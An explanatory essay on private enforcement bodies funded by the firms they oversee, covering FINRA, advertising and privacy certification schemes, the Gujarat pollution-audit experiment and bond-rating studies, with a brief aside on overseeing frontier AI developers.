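# Private enforcement bodies paid by the firms they oversee, and whether they could oversee AI developers

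## What are delegated private enforcement bodies, and who pays them?

A delegated private enforcement body is a non-government organization that a law, a regulator or an industry relies on to check whether firms follow rules and to act when they don't. Examples include the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints about British advertisements, and the companies that certify how other companies handle personal data. Most of their money comes, directly or indirectly, from the industries they oversee.

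Private checking is common in American regulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes private assessors for imported food, children's products, medical devices and mobile phones in its recommendation *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). Those assessors mostly test products or inspect factories, and the agency keeps the power to enforce. An enforcement body also handles complaints and disciplines firms. It often has a supervising agency, a public authority that can approve, correct, punish or replace it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the private programs that police children's privacy online.

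### Why governments delegate

The oldest argument for delegating enforcement to private bodies is that it costs the government less. In 1938 Congress gave legal standing to private associations of dealers who traded securities outside the stock exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) recounts that congressional committees warned at the time that direct regulation would mean "the multiplication of branch offices" and a large rise in public spending. The government later tried direct regulation on a small scale. For 18 years the SEC itself regulated brokers who had not joined a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes or enforces rules for that industry. Congress ended the program in 1983, after a House committee found that it was needlessly costly and duplicated the work of the brokers' own association.

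Another reason to delegate is expertise, which is partly a matter of cost too. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, treats the legislature as a principal choosing an agent. A trade body already knows how its trade works, so it spends less on working out sensible rules and spotting breaches. Its less formal procedures also make its rules cheaper to amend. Cook (2017), in *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, a speech by FINRA's chief executive, adds that an SRO can demand more than the law does. FINRA's members must observe "just and equitable principles of trade", a standard that covers unfair conduct falling short of fraud.

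Fast rule changes and competitive pay matter most in industries that change quickly, and both come up in proposals to extend this form of oversight to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a minor change to the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it, while a full rewrite often takes a few months. Thomas also argues that an industry-funded body, free of government salary limits, could pay market wages to people who would otherwise work for the developers.

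Delegation saves the public less than it appears to, because the government still pays to supervise the private body, a cost ACUS tells agencies to count. Ogus notes that the costs of self-regulation never appear in public accounts, which gives governments a reason to favor it whether or not it works. Delegation also risks capture, where an overseer serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. Ogus quotes Kay's 1988 claim that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset".

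### The steps of enforcement

Private enforcement bodies do not always write the rules they enforce. FINRA drafts its own rules but, with few exceptions, needs the SEC to approve them. A children's privacy program writes its own guidelines, but these must protect children at least about as well as the FTC's rule does. Privacy accountability agents, which certify companies under schemes for moving personal data across borders, usually apply requirements that the participating governments have agreed on.

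Some bodies check a company before admitting it. A company seeking privacy certification fills in a questionnaire about its own practices, and the certifying agent reviews the answers in confidence. The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) allows the company and the agent to consult repeatedly until the application is in order. FINRA approves each new brokerage before it opens and examines it within a year. Advertising bodies have no admission check because anyone may advertise without joining one.

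Monitoring means that the body looks for breaches without waiting for somebody to report one. Children's privacy programs, for example, must review every member at least once a year, and the ASA scans online advertisements with software. Complaints come from outside the body, from customers, competitors and sometimes campaign groups.

The body then investigates and makes a finding. An accountability agent must investigate at once if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, according to APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, the intergovernmental group whose privacy scheme the Global CBPR Forum built on). If the agent confirms the breach, it must tell the company what to fix and by when, then verify the fix. At the National Advertising Division (NAD), an American body that mostly judges disputes between competing advertisers, the advertiser bears the burden of proof.

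The body decides whether to impose a sanction. The sanctions APEC lists for agents include suspending the company's right to show the certification seal, ending the certification, publicizing the breach and imposing a monetary penalty. NAD has far fewer options. It recommends changes to the advertisement and closes the case if the advertiser agrees to make them.

The last step is to refer a firm that will not comply to a public authority. NAD refers advertisers that refuse to take part or reject its recommendations, usually to the FTC, and announces each referral in a press release. An accountability agent must refer a company if the agent reasonably believes that an uncorrected breach also violates the law. Referral is optional for children's privacy programs, because the FTC's rule also accepts other forms of discipline, such as public reporting of the program's own actions.

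### Three legal positions

FINRA's power comes from a federal statute, which lets the SEC register a national association of brokers only if the association can enforce securities law and its own rules against its members. The association's rules must also provide for discipline, from censure and fines up to expulsion. Brokers have to belong to FINRA to trade, so expulsion ends a firm's business.

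Membership was voluntary for decades. An association that investment banks formed in 1936 attracted only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 securities dealers, and the SEC saw that it was not regulating the market effectively. The 1938 law gave such associations official status but did not require anyone to join. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, when it closed the SEC's program of direct regulation.

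Other bodies are recognized by a regulator or a group of governments, but firms can choose whether to use them. One example is a children's privacy safe harbor program, a privately run compliance scheme whose members the regulator treats as meeting a law. Under the FTC's rule, set out in *Safe harbor programs* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a website that follows an approved program's guidelines counts as complying with the main requirements of the children's privacy rule. The FTC has explained that, in most circumstances, such a website faces the program's discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation. The FTC can revoke its approval of a program at any time.

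Accountability agents also depend on recognition, which members of the Global CBPR Forum grant for one year at first and then for two years at a time. APEC's list of recognized agents includes government agencies in Singapore and South Korea, so not every agent is private.

The third position is voluntary membership or participation, with no grant of power from the state. Participation in NAD is voluntary, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs it. NAD cannot fine anyone, so it relies on the prospect of a call from an FTC lawyer. The ASA is harder to classify. Industry created it and can withhold its funding, but the ASA insists that no advertiser can opt out of its rulings, and it calls its system "self-/co-regulation". It also does some paid work for Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

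These categories apply to schemes rather than organizations, so one organization can fall into more than one. BBB National Programs, for example, runs NAD as a voluntary scheme and is also on APEC's list of recognized accountability agents. The categories also don't measure independence from government. Ogus distinguishes the legal force of a body's rules from its autonomy, and the two don't always go together. FINRA has the strongest powers of the bodies described here and also the closest government supervision.

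### Three ways of paying

A client fee is a payment by a firm to an overseer that the firm chose and could leave for a competitor. According to ACUS, regulated firms in third-party programs generally contract with their assessors and pay them. Accountability agents and safe harbor programs are paid this way. In the United States, APEC lists four agents that companies can choose from. APEC restricts the other services an agent may sell to a company it certifies, and an agent must report any significant financial arrangement with that company. These rules limit side business, but an agent that drops a client still loses that client's fee.

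A compulsory assessment is a charge that every firm in an industry must pay to one overseer. FINRA, which oversees brokers, is funded this way and takes no taxpayer money. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), most of its funding comes from three regulatory fees, which are based on a firm's revenue, its trading activity, and the number and role of its registered staff. A broker that dislikes a FINRA ruling cannot take its fees to a more lenient overseer, because there is no other, but the industry as a whole may still press for lower fees or lighter rules.

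A levy is a charge on an activity, usually collected by someone other than the overseer. British advertisers pay 0.1% of their spending on most kinds of advertising, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, the advertiser's media agency adds the charge to its invoice and passes the money to a separate finance board. Neither the ASA nor the board knows which advertisers pay. Payment is voluntary, but the ASA's rulings also apply to advertisers that don't pay.

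In principle, the levy separates the firms that pay from the body that judges them more than the other funding methods do. But ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* acknowledges that the levy relies heavily on spending that passes through agencies, and much online advertising does not go through them. Google, Meta and TikTok now contribute directly, and their payments cannot be anonymous as the levy is.

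NAD doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A company that complains about a rival's advertisement pays a filing fee, which rises with the complaining company's revenue. BBB National Programs charges its corporate partners at least $12,000 for a fast-track case. When NAD opens a case from its own monitoring, the advertiser pays nothing.

| Body | Legal position | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy accountability agents | Recognition by participating governments, for limited terms | The certified company (client fee) |
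| Children's privacy safe harbor programs (US) | Recognition by the FTC | The member website or app company (client fee) |
| FINRA (US brokers) | Power given by statute; membership compulsory | Every broker (compulsory assessment) |
| National Advertising Division (US) | Voluntary, with referral to the FTC | The complaining competitor (filing fee) |
| Advertising Standards Authority (UK) | Voluntary, with some co-regulation | Advertisers, through their agencies (levy); large platforms directly |

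### How to read complaint and sanction counts

Most of these bodies publish or report how many complaints they receive and how often they punish. The figures are easy to misread. A low number of complaints may mean that firms behave well, and it may equally mean that nobody is in a position to object. It helps to break the number into its parts:

Complaints received = breaches × chance that someone notices × chance that the person complains to this body

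Two enforcement bodies can report the same number of complaints each year even if one body's firms break the rules 100 times as often. Suppose bodies A and B each oversee 200 firms. A's firms commit 40 breaches a year. Half are noticed, and half of those lead to a complaint, so A receives 10 complaints. B's firms commit 4,000 breaches a year, inside computer systems that customers never see. Only 1% are noticed, and a quarter of those lead to a complaint, so B also receives 10.

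Now add body C, which also receives 10 complaints but oversees 2,000 firms.

| | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms overseen | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Breaches a year | 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Chance that someone notices | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that the person complains to this body | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Complaints received | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Complaints per 100 firms | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
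| Breaches per firm | 0.2 | 20 | 0.02 |

Dividing complaints by the number of firms separates A from C, whose firms really are ten times better behaved. Without that step, a body could appear to have a worse record simply because it had grown. But A and B have the same complaint rate, so separating them requires evidence that doesn't depend on outsiders noticing breaches. The obvious source is inspection. If each body inspected 20 of its firms at random, and its inspectors missed nothing, A would find about 4 breaches and B about 400.

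The chance that someone will notice a violation varies a lot between industries. Advertisements are public, and competitors have reason to study them. A customer cheated by a broker may notice the loss without knowing its cause. When a company breaks its promises by sharing someone's data, that person often doesn't notice.

Willingness to complain also varies between countries. In 2025 the ASA handled almost three-quarters of all advertising complaints made in Europe, according to *Breakfast event*, an invitation from ISBA, the British advertisers' trade association, and Asbof, the ASA's finance board. This is probably because people in Britain know where to complain and find it easy, rather than because Britain produces three-quarters of Europe's bad advertisements.

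Sanction counts also depend on whether the body learns of a breach, finds against the firm, and chooses to punish it instead of accepting a promise to improve. If a body never expels a member, its members may be honest, it may be missing breaches, or it may be lenient, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone. The SEC described a similar problem with funding in 2004, writing that unless something goes visibly wrong, it can be difficult to tell an SRO that underfunds its regulatory work from one that is merely efficient.

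Accountability agents must release complaint statistics, and the Global CBPR Forum keeps a public directory of certified companies, so anyone can calculate the number of complaints per certified company. Safe harbor programs must publish lists of their members. Since October 2025, they must also send the FTC copies of consumer complaints and a description of each disciplinary action every year. The rule does not require them to publish the complaints, so the public can't calculate a similar rate from the required disclosures alone.

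## Does being paid by the firms overseen make an overseer lenient?

An overseer paid by the firms it oversees has a reason to go easy on them. The strength of that reason depends on whether a firm can choose its overseer and whether anyone checks the overseer's work. The best evidence comes from pollution auditors in India and credit rating agencies in the United States, because researchers could compare the same overseers under different payment rules.

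### When a firm can take its fees elsewhere

Suppose an overseer that lives on client fees finds that a client breaks the rules. Failing the client puts its fees at risk, while passing it risks discovery. Passing the client pays when

F > p × L

Here F is the future fees the overseer would lose by failing the client, p is the chance that somebody discovers the false pass, and L is what the overseer would then lose, such as its license and all its other clients.

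In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for its annual audit. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 factories a year. The state recertified the teams every two years.

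Suppose an audit firm with one team finds a violation in its first year at a factory. Failing the factory puts two more annual fees at risk, so F is 48,000 rupees. If the state discovers a false report and bars the firm for two years, the firm loses 15 fees a year, so L is 720,000 rupees. A false report is then profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 48,000 ÷ 720,000, or 1 in 15. At a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be 144,000 rupees, three times the fees at stake, so the firm would earn more by reporting honestly. This assumes that the state bars the firms it catches.

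The break-even chance is 1 in 15 because the auditor has 15 clients. It equals one divided by the number of clients if they all pay the same fee and the overseer would lose either one of them or all of them for the same length of time. With 100 clients, a 1% chance of discovery is enough to remove the financial reason for a single false pass, while with three clients the chance must be one in three. Client fees are therefore riskier in an industry with very few firms, such as frontier AI development, unless the overseer has plenty of other business.

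The inequality leaves out two incentives for leniency. A reputation for leniency may attract new clients as well as keep old ones, and careful checking costs money. Duflo and her coauthors estimate that actually taking and analyzing the samples would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing so. That is more than the average fee, so an honest auditor could lose money on the job even if no client ever left.

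### When every firm must pay

Under a compulsory assessment, F is close to zero for any single firm, which leaves the danger of leniency toward the whole industry.

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this danger mathematically. In the model, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) polices agents, such as stockbrokers, who compete for customers. It decides in advance how often to investigate an agent for fraud and how heavily to punish it. The model assumes the SRO wants its members to be as well off as possible.

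*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) models a customer who hires an agent to make an investment. The customer can't see whether the investment turns out well, so the agent can report a good result as bad and keep the difference. Either a penalty for lying or a success fee can keep the agent honest. The penalty works only if the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates often enough. The success fee, paid when the agent reports a good result, must be large enough to make honesty worthwhile, and the less the SRO investigates, the larger the fee has to be.

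A simplified version shows how lax enforcement moves money from customers to agents. Suppose a good investment returns 200 and a bad one 20, as in Van Koten and Ortmann, and an agent caught lying loses the hidden money but pays no further fine. An agent who reports a good result as bad then keeps the difference of 180, unless the SRO investigates.

| Chance of investigation | Smallest success fee that keeps the agent honest | Left for the customer from a good result |
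|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 |
| 1 in 3 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 in 3 | 60 | 140 |

With no investigations, the customer ends up with 20 whatever happens, and the agents take the whole gain from good investments without lying or agreeing on a price. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), which uses an earlier version of the model, finds that if agents don't mind risk, control over enforcement lets them earn what a monopolist would, even though they compete.

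The SRO still investigates, because otherwise customers who can put their money somewhere better would leave. It chooses the rate of investigation that gives its members the best combination of high fees and many customers. That rate rises when customers have better alternatives. Cheaper investigations don't reliably raise it, and sometimes lower it.

DeMarzo and his coauthors then add a government that can also investigate. It sees how often the SRO investigates, then decides whether to add its own investigations. Government investigations cost more than the SRO's, and customers pay for them, which drives some customers away. Van Koten and Ortmann calculated the payoffs for a case in which a government investigation costs four times as much as the SRO's and each side chooses among three rates of investigation.

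| SRO's investigation rate | Members' payoff if there is no government | Government's best reply | Members' payoff after that reply | Customers' payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

Without government oversight, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32% of the time, which gives its members a payoff of 17 and customers a payoff of 7. When the government can also investigate, the SRO does best by investigating 67% of the time, because at that rate the government has no reason to act. Customers' payoff rises to 13, even though the government never opens an investigation.

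The members gain very little by cooperating in this example, since they get 11 instead of 10. If the SRO came to believe that the government would not act, it could go back to 32% and collect 17. The government also has to know how often the SRO investigates. In the model it observes the rate, but a real supervising agency has to find out.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction on 168 people in a laboratory at a Prague university. Half played the SRO and half the government, playing 10 rounds for real money. Fewer than half of the pairs reached the predicted outcome at first, but 50% to 60% did by the last few rounds. Random choices would have led to it 11% of the time. By the end, people playing the government picked their best reply more than 90% of the time. People playing the SRO did worse, since they had to work out in advance what the government would do. The payoffs came from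 the model and the players could see them, so the experiment tests whether people respond to these incentives, not whether real SROs face them.

Whether an SRO serves its members also depends on who owns it. *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) argues that a stock exchange owned by outside shareholders may enforce customer protection rules more strictly than one owned by its members.

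### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on client fees is a randomized experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid. Auditors visited three times a year and sent their readings to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to rotate off a factory after three years, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, by 2009 regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

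Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit these audits. They randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers required each factory to use an auditor they had assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck from the start.

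In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the college teams also rechecked a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the recheck readings. Honest measurement seems unlikely to explain these differences.

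Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the change can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest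 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within legal limits hardly changed, because the cleanup happened at the dirtiest factories. This is probably because the board was much more likely to act against severe pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. More honest audits changed behavior where a public authority was likely to act on them.

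The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have contributed. But it started for everyone under the new rules at once, so this comparison wasn't randomized.

Duflo and her coauthors argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who wasn't rechecked could pocket the higher pay and still write a false report, and if auditors weren't assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still win them business. Random assignment removes F from the inequality, rechecks raise p, and the higher fee pays for the work.

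The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing the source of the money would have been enough on its own. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and her coauthors warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

The board approved the main reforms in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. Factories still pay for their own audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed.

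### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, offer a closer test of the effect of who pays, separate from other factors. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier, so in the years between, the same bond could carry a Moody's rating that the issuer had paid for and an S&P rating that investors had paid for.

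*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain why the difference disappeared, because Moody's was rating the same ones.

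The rise was modest, averaging about 20% of a rating category in Jiang and colleagues' sample of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. That lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a paying issuer shares more confidential information with the agency. It finds that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began charging issuers. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. The pattern among risky bonds could reflect either leniency or better information, since private information would probably also help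 most with risky companies.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. This counts against the explanation that the agency had learned good news about its old clients, because those clients should then have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

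A study summarized by the journal Review of Finance found that rating agencies rated a class of securities most optimistically when it brought them the most revenue. Defenders of issuer payment point to how well ratings predict defaults. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. That shows the agencies put securities in roughly the right order, but the order would be the same if they had rated everything two grades too high.

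Charging someone other than the overseen firm can also bias the overseer toward the new payer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favor what those investors want. The payer is also only one influence on strictness. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compares three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Of these three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

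### When self-regulation works

Self-regulation can fail even where no overseer is competing for clients. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the program to test whether shared norms and pressure from other members would improve firms' behavior, or whether, without explicit penalties, some firms would take the benefits of membership without doing the work.

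The results supported the pessimists. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry program, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that one firm's bad behavior often damages the whole industry's reputation, so each firm has an incentive to leave the work of protecting it to others. A program with a good reputation may also appeal most to firms that need to improve their own.

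The industry defended the program but also changed it. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Pressure from a public regulator can make firms more likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had made such promises. Facilities followed through more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

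*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related study by Toffel and Short, found the same divide. Facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but there was evidence of this only among facilities with clean records. Regulators also scrutinized self-policing facilities less. That saves inspectors' time, but if close surveillance helps make firms keep their promises, relaxing it for a firm with a bad record is a mistake.

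### Does reputation keep overseers honest?

The usual defense of client fees is that an overseer's approval is worth buying only if people trust it, so an overseer that passed every firm would soon lose its clients. In the inequality, a good reputation makes L larger, because an overseer caught being lenient would lose future business even if no regulator punished it.

The Gujarat audits allow a direct test because the researchers knew how accurate each auditor was. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the old rules. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the rechecks found, although the gap was too large to put down to chance for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. Auditors did have reputations in this market, as the head of the pollution board said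 that it knew the good ones from the bad ones.

More accurate auditors seem to have been paid more. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy were paid about 2,800 rupees more per audit than those at the 25th, or 12% of the average fee, but with so few auditors this could be chance. Factories that hired the more accurate auditors also faced 22% fewer costly penalties from the board. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they were clean, while dirtier factories mostly stayed with inaccurate ones.

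So reputation kept some honest auditors in business but didn't make the market as a whole honest. A factory with something to hide didn't want an accurate audit, and the old rules let it choose another auditor. Reputation may work better where there are only a few, well-known overseers. But Duflo and her coauthors observe that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

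An industry body can also weaken the pressure that reputation puts on its members to be honest. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models customers who can either punish an agent for a poor result, taking it as a sign of dishonesty, or rely on investigations, which are costly but penalize only proven fraud. When agents form a self-regulatory organization that conducts its own investigations, these can replace the reputational penalties. The agents gain, and their customers can end up worse off than if the organization had never existed.

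## How many complaints do privacy accountability agents receive, and what do they punish?

Accountability agents receive few complaints, and those complaints rarely lead a company to change anything. TRUSTe, the agent with the fullest record, handled 278 complaints about certified companies between March 2022 and February 2024. Three ended with a change to somebody's data or account. Two other American agents had received no complaints by 2024. It is harder to tell how often agents suspend or expel companies, because TRUSTe's published tables don't include those figures.

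### How certification works

In 2011, APEC endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which certifies companies that move personal data between countries, according to NCC Group's *APEC and Global CBPR and PRP Certifications*. The Global CBPR Forum, founded in 2022, opened the system to countries outside APEC. It launched its own certificates in June 2025, according to the Forum's *The Global CBPR and Global PRP System are now live* (2025). A related certificate, Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP), is for companies that handle data on another company's behalf.

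APEC lists eight recognized accountability agents. The four American agents are TRUSTe (a brand of the compliance company TrustArc), Schellman, NCC Group and BBB National Programs. The other four are JIPDEC in Japan, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. The Global CBPR Forum has recognized the same eight. According to its *Privacy Certifications*, only companies with headquarters in those five places can be certified.

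The Forum's directory lists each certified company, the agent that certified it and the date its certificate expires. Few companies are certified. TRUSTe, the first agent APEC recognized, in 2013, had 58 companies in its CBPR and PRP programs in the year to February 2024, down from 65 the year before.

An agent has to decide whether the answers in a company's questionnaire are true. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Application Materials and APEC Joint Oversight Panel Recommendation Report* (2025) describes how one agent, Schellman, does this. Schellman asks for documents that support the answers, interviews the staff responsible, observes some of the processes and inspects audit records. It gives the company a list of things to correct, checks the corrections and only then issues the seal. The company repeats this procedure every year.

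Between reviews, agents rely on lighter checks. BBB National Programs tracks changes to each certified company's privacy notice and requires companies to report changes in their practices before making them. But tracking a notice won't reveal that a company has stopped keeping the promises in it.

Agents differ in how long they give a company to fix a breach. BBB National Programs sends a warning letter and then a notice allowing 10 business days, according to the APEC Joint Oversight Panel's *JOP Recommendation Report* (2024). If the company misses the deadline, it is suspended and loses the seal. The contract allows BBB National Programs to terminate after 15 business days. Schellman allows up to six months, or until the annual recertification in cases such as a merger, but suspends the certificate in the meantime.

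An American company that joins the system must publicly declare that it will follow the rules. If it breaks them, the FTC can treat the declaration as a deceptive practice. This power gives force to an agent's threat to refer a company to the FTC, since the agent itself can do little more than withdraw a seal the company chose to buy.

### What people complained to TRUSTe about

Two annual reports, TRUSTe (2023) and TrustArc's *Annual Report APEC CBPR and PRP Complaint Statistics and Case Studies* (2024), sort every complaint by subject and by outcome. Each report also divides the complaints into three groups, based on which certificates the companies held. The tables below combine these groups. Each year runs from March to February.

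| Subject of the complaint | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to contact the company | 73 | 12 |
| Unable to change or remove personal information | 48 | 8 |
| Incomprehensible, such as random typing | 39 | 5 |
| Account hacked, disabled or suspended | 26 | 3 |
| Billing or payments | 12 | 4 |
| Help with a feature | 12 | 2 |
| Unable to unsubscribe | 9 | 1 |
| Trouble opening or reaching an account | 7 | 3 |
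| Personal information shared with an unauthorized third party | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **239** | **39** |

TRUSTe classed 176 of the 239 complaints in the first year (74%), and 28 of the 39 in the second, as concerning one of the privacy principles that certified companies must follow. This classification makes most of the complaints sound more serious than they were. TRUSTe seems to file complaints about unreachable companies under the principle of accountability, because the number of complaints about unreachable companies almost exactly matches the number filed under that principle. These complaints make up about two-fifths of the 176.

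TRUSTe also requires people to contact the company before they complain. Many complainants say on the form that they haven't, or that they wrote to the company less than 24 hours earlier. So some of the 73 people who said they couldn't reach a company had made little effort to do so.

The same rule keeps other complaints out of the count. As intended, TRUSTe never hears about problems that the company settles itself. It also never hears from people who write to the company, get no answer and give up.

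Few of the 278 complaints were about hidden misuse of data, and only four alleged that a company had shared personal information with an unauthorized third party. Most were about things people could see for themselves, such as a locked account or an email address they couldn't delete.

| How the complaint ended | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed on procedural grounds | 85 | 13 |
| Outside TRUSTe's authority | 71 | 15 |
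| TRUSTe gave the complainant information | 58 | 9 |
| No action required | 16 | 0 |
| TRUSTe helped or obtained a reply, but the company did not have to change anything | 4 | 1 |
| Resolved without TRUSTe | 3 | 0 |
| Data removed, account closed or login details validated | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **239** | **39** |

Procedural grounds include duplicate complaints, invalid email addresses, and complainants who stopped replying or refused to let TRUSTe pass their details to the company. That refusal may be natural for someone already worried about privacy.

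Agents must also publish anonymized notes on selected cases. TRUSTe's notes include two cases from 2022 in which people who had struggled to delete their information succeeded within 10 and 18 days of complaining to TRUSTe. This helped the people involved, but it was more like customer service than discipline.

In a third case, somebody asked a company to disable an account so that nobody could log in to it. The company replied that it had no way to disable an account while keeping its data. Fifty-seven days after TRUSTe's first message, the company offered to replace the email address on the account with one that didn't work. The whole case took 145 days. TRUSTe normally expects a written answer within 10 business days, and the rules require companies to make deletions within a reasonable time. The case note mentions no warning or penalty.

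An agent may be able to do even less when the company is a data processor. In another case, the company explained that it only handled data on a client's instructions and had forwarded the request to the client. TRUSTe closed the complaint because it had no authority to demand anything further.

### Why the number fell by 84%

TrustArc says complaints fell from 239 to 39 because its clientele changed to include more companies that sell to other businesses and fewer with many consumers. It doesn't claim that the fall reflects a large improvement in behavior.

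The earlier figures fit this explanation. In the year to February 2022, TRUSTe had 43 companies and received 234 complaints. The next year the number of companies rose by half, but complaints rose by only 2%. Complaints per company fell from 5.4 to 3.7 and then to 0.7. Complaints about companies that held only the CBPR certificate rose from 115 to 150, then fell to zero. Probably a few companies with large consumer audiences accounted for most of the complaints, and the total fell sharply when they left or changed certificates.

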